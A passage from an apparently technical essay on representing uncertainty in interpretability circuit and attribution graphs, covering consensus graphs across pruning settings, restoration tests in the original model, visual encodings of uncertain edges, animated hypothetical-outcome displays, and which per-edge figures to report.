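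Parekh also used a grid of 25 settings, for which the consensus had only 180 edges and retained 0.72 of the influence. The grid includes the setting that gave 625 edges, so other settings must have removed 445 of them. These graphs are not nested, probably because edges are pruned after nodes, and a weak edge has more competitors when more nodes remain. Here the score identifies edges that survive one tight setting but not other reasonable ones, which no single graph shows. The best comparison for this consensus would be a single graph pruned to 180 edges in the ordinary way.

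### Testing the consensus in the original model

Parekh tested whether the consensus picks out places that matter in the original model. In each test, Parekh damaged a random half of the model's activity at different layers and word positions, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with activity from another prompt. Parekh then restored some places from a normal run and measured how far the score of the right next token recovered, averaged over 20 prompts.

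| Places restored | Recovery after zeroing | Recovery after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 19.4 | 7.34 |
| Random | 6.8 | 3.48 |
| Matched places outside the consensus | 1.6 | 0.43 |

After zeroing, the consensus did better than random places on 18 of the 20 prompts and better than matched places on 17. A sign test, which counts wins and losses, gives p = 0.0004 for the first comparison and p = 0.0026 for the second. (The abstract gives 0.0004 for the matched comparison.) After swapping, the consensus did better on only 12 and 13 prompts respectively, and neither result was significant (p = 0.50 and 0.26).

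The consensus does better on average in both versions, but the effect varies a lot between prompts. The experiment also restored whole places in the network and did not test individual arrows, so it supports the choice of nodes more than the claim that an arrow with a score of 1 deserves more trust than one with a score of 1/3.

A high score is also no evidence that the replacement model is true to the original. All the pruned graphs for a prompt come from one attribution run, so an arrow created by a fault in the replacement model could survive every setting and score 1. This is a serious possibility because replacement models are imperfect copies. Parekh leaves comparing graphs from several replacement models to future work. That would help, but different replacement models could share a fault, so researchers still need to test important arrows by changing the original model.

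### Lines that look uncertain

Once researchers have a number for an edge's uncertainty, they can show it in how they draw the line. If the line's width already shows the edge's strength, readers need to be able to judge strength and uncertainty separately.

Guo, Huang and Laidlaw (2015), in *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*, tested this in 5,760 trials with 20 students, using random graphs of 18 nodes and 25 edges. Each edge had a strength and a certainty, both on a five-point scale. Strength appeared as width, hue or saturation (how vivid the colour was), and certainty as lightness, blur, grain (the texture of the line) or transparency. In one task, students had five seconds to decide whether a graph contained an edge of a given level. In the other, they had three seconds to decide which of two graphs had the higher strength or certainty overall.

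The best mark for certainty depended on the mark for strength. When hue showed strength, students judged certainty 12.1 percent more accurately from grain than from lightness. They judged certainty from lightness 14.6 percent more accurately when width showed strength than when hue did. The mark for certainty also affected how well students judged strength. When the levels were easy to tell apart, students judged strength from width 21.7 percent more accurately if certainty appeared as lightness than if it appeared as blur. The likely reason, according to *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), is that blurring a shape makes it look wider.

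People without instructions tend to choose other marks. In *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization*, Sterzik, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2023) asked 18 people to draw uncertain lines without colour in eight tasks, including maps, timelines and graphs. Of the 145 drawings, 113 used dashes, 77 width and 45 lightness, often in combination. Only two used blur, perhaps because it is hard to draw. In about half of the drawings with dashes, the dashes stood for a single level of uncertainty. Where people used several kinds of dashes, they didn't always agree on which kind meant more certainty.

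Sterzik and colleagues then had another 20 people compare pairs of lines shown for a fifth of a second. They concluded from the results that people could distinguish at most 23 levels of width, 13 of dashes and 11 of lightness. But the widest of these lines was 27.6 pixels across, which would be impractical in a crowded graph. With widths limited to 7 pixels, people could distinguish only ten levels.

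For a circuit graph, these results favour width for an edge's strength and lightness for how often it survives. Dashes would suit a yes-or-no fact, such as whether anyone has tested the edge in the original model. But Guo and colleagues tested only whether people could read the marks, and their graphs were far smaller than most attribution graphs. A reader could take a pale line to mean a weak effect, so the graph needs a key.

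Showing uncertain edges also means drawing more edges. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Sets* (2023) describes the same problem in diagrams that link items to sets. An item of unknown membership needs a link to every set it might belong to, and these links quickly clutter the diagram. One remedy in the paper is to replace the full links with a small fan of short lines. In a circuit graph, a similar fan could show that a node has other possible inputs without drawing a full edge from each one.

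### Showing a series of possible graphs

A reader who judges every edge correctly may still be unable to judge a path. Suppose a path has three edges and each appears in 80 percent of repeated searches. If the edges vary independently, the whole path appears in about 51 percent of searches (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they always appear together, the path appears in 80 percent, and if no two are ever missing from the same search, it appears in 40 percent.

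*Visualizing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Graphs with Network Hypothetical Outcome Plots (NetHOPs)* (Zhang, Adar and Hullman, 2021) proposes showing an animated series of whole graphs instead. Each frame contains only definite edges, and an edge with a probability of 80 percent appears in 80 percent of frames. Viewers can judge how likely a path is by how often all its edges appear together. Nodes keep roughly the same positions so that viewers can follow them from frame to frame.

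They tested the method on two networks of 21 managers, one for friendship and one for advice. Each manager had reported who they thought was connected to whom, and the probability of an edge was the share of managers who reported it. The researchers drew 150 sample graphs from each network. They asked 51 people experienced in network analysis to estimate properties such as path length, the number of isolated nodes and how often an edge occurred.

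On average, the estimates were within 11 percent of the true values for the 150 graphs. People were good at spotting isolated nodes and worst at judging density (the share of possible edges that are present), which some misjudged by roughly 40 percentage points. The most accurate participants tended to choose slower animations, at about one second per graph.

These participants were unusually well prepared, since only 56 of the 173 people recruited passed a test of basic network concepts. Everyone saw the animation, so the study can't show whether it works better than marks on edges. Studies of simpler charts have compared animation with other displays. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that animated samples helped people judge how reliably one quantity exceeds another. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical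 Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, report that animation greatly improves estimates of probabilities that involve several variables. Judging a path through a graph also requires estimating such a probability, but graphs are much harder to take in at a glance.

Watching an animation also takes time. *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (2023) uses 1,000 sample networks, each shown for 0.2 seconds, so one full loop lasts 200 seconds.

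### Two edges that each appear half the time

Suppose researchers repeat a circuit search on 100 resampled datasets. Edges A and B are two routes from the same feature to the output, and each appears in 50 of the 100 circuits. At least three situations fit these counts.

| Circuits containing | A and B are alternatives | A and B occur together | A and B are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 50 | 0 | 25 |
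| Only B | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Both | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| At least one route | 100 | 50 | 75 |

The marks on A and B are the same in all three situations, whether we use pale lines, dashes or the label "50%". Like marks in the cells of the printer table, they can't show a link between two elements. Yet if A and B are alternatives, every circuit has a route from the feature to the output, whereas if they occur together, half the circuits have none.

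A strict consensus makes this worse by leaving out both edges, since neither appears in every circuit. The drawing then has no route even when all 100 circuits have one. The union shows both routes, though in the first situation no circuit contains both. Parekh calls influential edges with middling scores "alternative pathways", but we can't tell from the scores alone whether these edges replace each other. In the nested example, every edge in the smallest graph also appears in the larger ones, so the added edges never replace the existing ones.

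A series of whole graphs does separate the three situations if each frame is a circuit from one of the repeated searches. Zhang and colleagues generated their samples by including or leaving out each edge independently. Doing this with A and B would give roughly the last column whichever situation was true. They note that their display can also show edges that depend on each other, but only if the samples preserve the dependence. Méloux and colleagues produced 100 circuits by resampling, which would preserve it, and they suggest treating such a set as a first approximation to a distribution over possible circuits.

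Even without animation, a page could show two small graphs for A and B side by side, each labelled "50 of 100 searches". This resembles Euler's separate drawings, but adds how often each case occurred. Larger circuits may rarely repeat exactly, so researchers would have to show a typical circuit for each group, as Franco and colleagues did. They could also give joint counts for the few edges their explanation depends on, since a graph of 625 edges has 195,000 pairs, far too many to list.

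Even if A and B alternate, the model may not have a backup path. One edge may displace the other because the circuit's size is limited, or the samples may contain different numbers of each type of prompt. To test for a backup path, researchers can switch off A alone, B alone and then both in the original model.

### What to state about each edge

A circuit graph could give the following information about an edge. The numbers are invented.

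| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Average effect, with its direction | Adds 0.42 to the score of "Mary" |
| Variation between prompts | Between 0.10 and 0.71 on the middle half of 200 prompts |
| Other samples | Appears in 93 of 100 resampled searches |
| Other wording | Appears in 8 of 10 sets of paraphrases |
| Other settings | Survives 18 of 25 pruning settings, which the caption lists |
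| Test in the original model | Switching off the source lowers the score by 0.30 |
| Links to other edges | Edge B appears in the 7 searches that lack this edge |

For an attribution graph of a single prompt, the rows about variation and other samples should read "one prompt only" until someone has tried more prompts. Any check that nobody has run should be marked "not tested" on the graph, because readers could mistake a blank for a good result.

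Combining these figures into one confidence score would hide which kind of doubt remains. If an edge survives every resampling but fails in the original model, the replacement model needs improving. An edge that works in the original model on only some prompts may need a label for its context. The drawing has room for perhaps two or three marks, such as width for strength, lightness for stability under resampling and dashes for edges that nobody has tested in the original model. The other figures can go in a table or appear when the reader selects an edge.

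The table should also include edges that the drawing leaves out. If the graph shows only edges that appear in at least half of the searches, it omits an edge that appears in 49 of 100, just as it omits one that never appears. Reporting the number of near misses and listing the strongest would help readers avoid assuming that every missing arrow means no influence.
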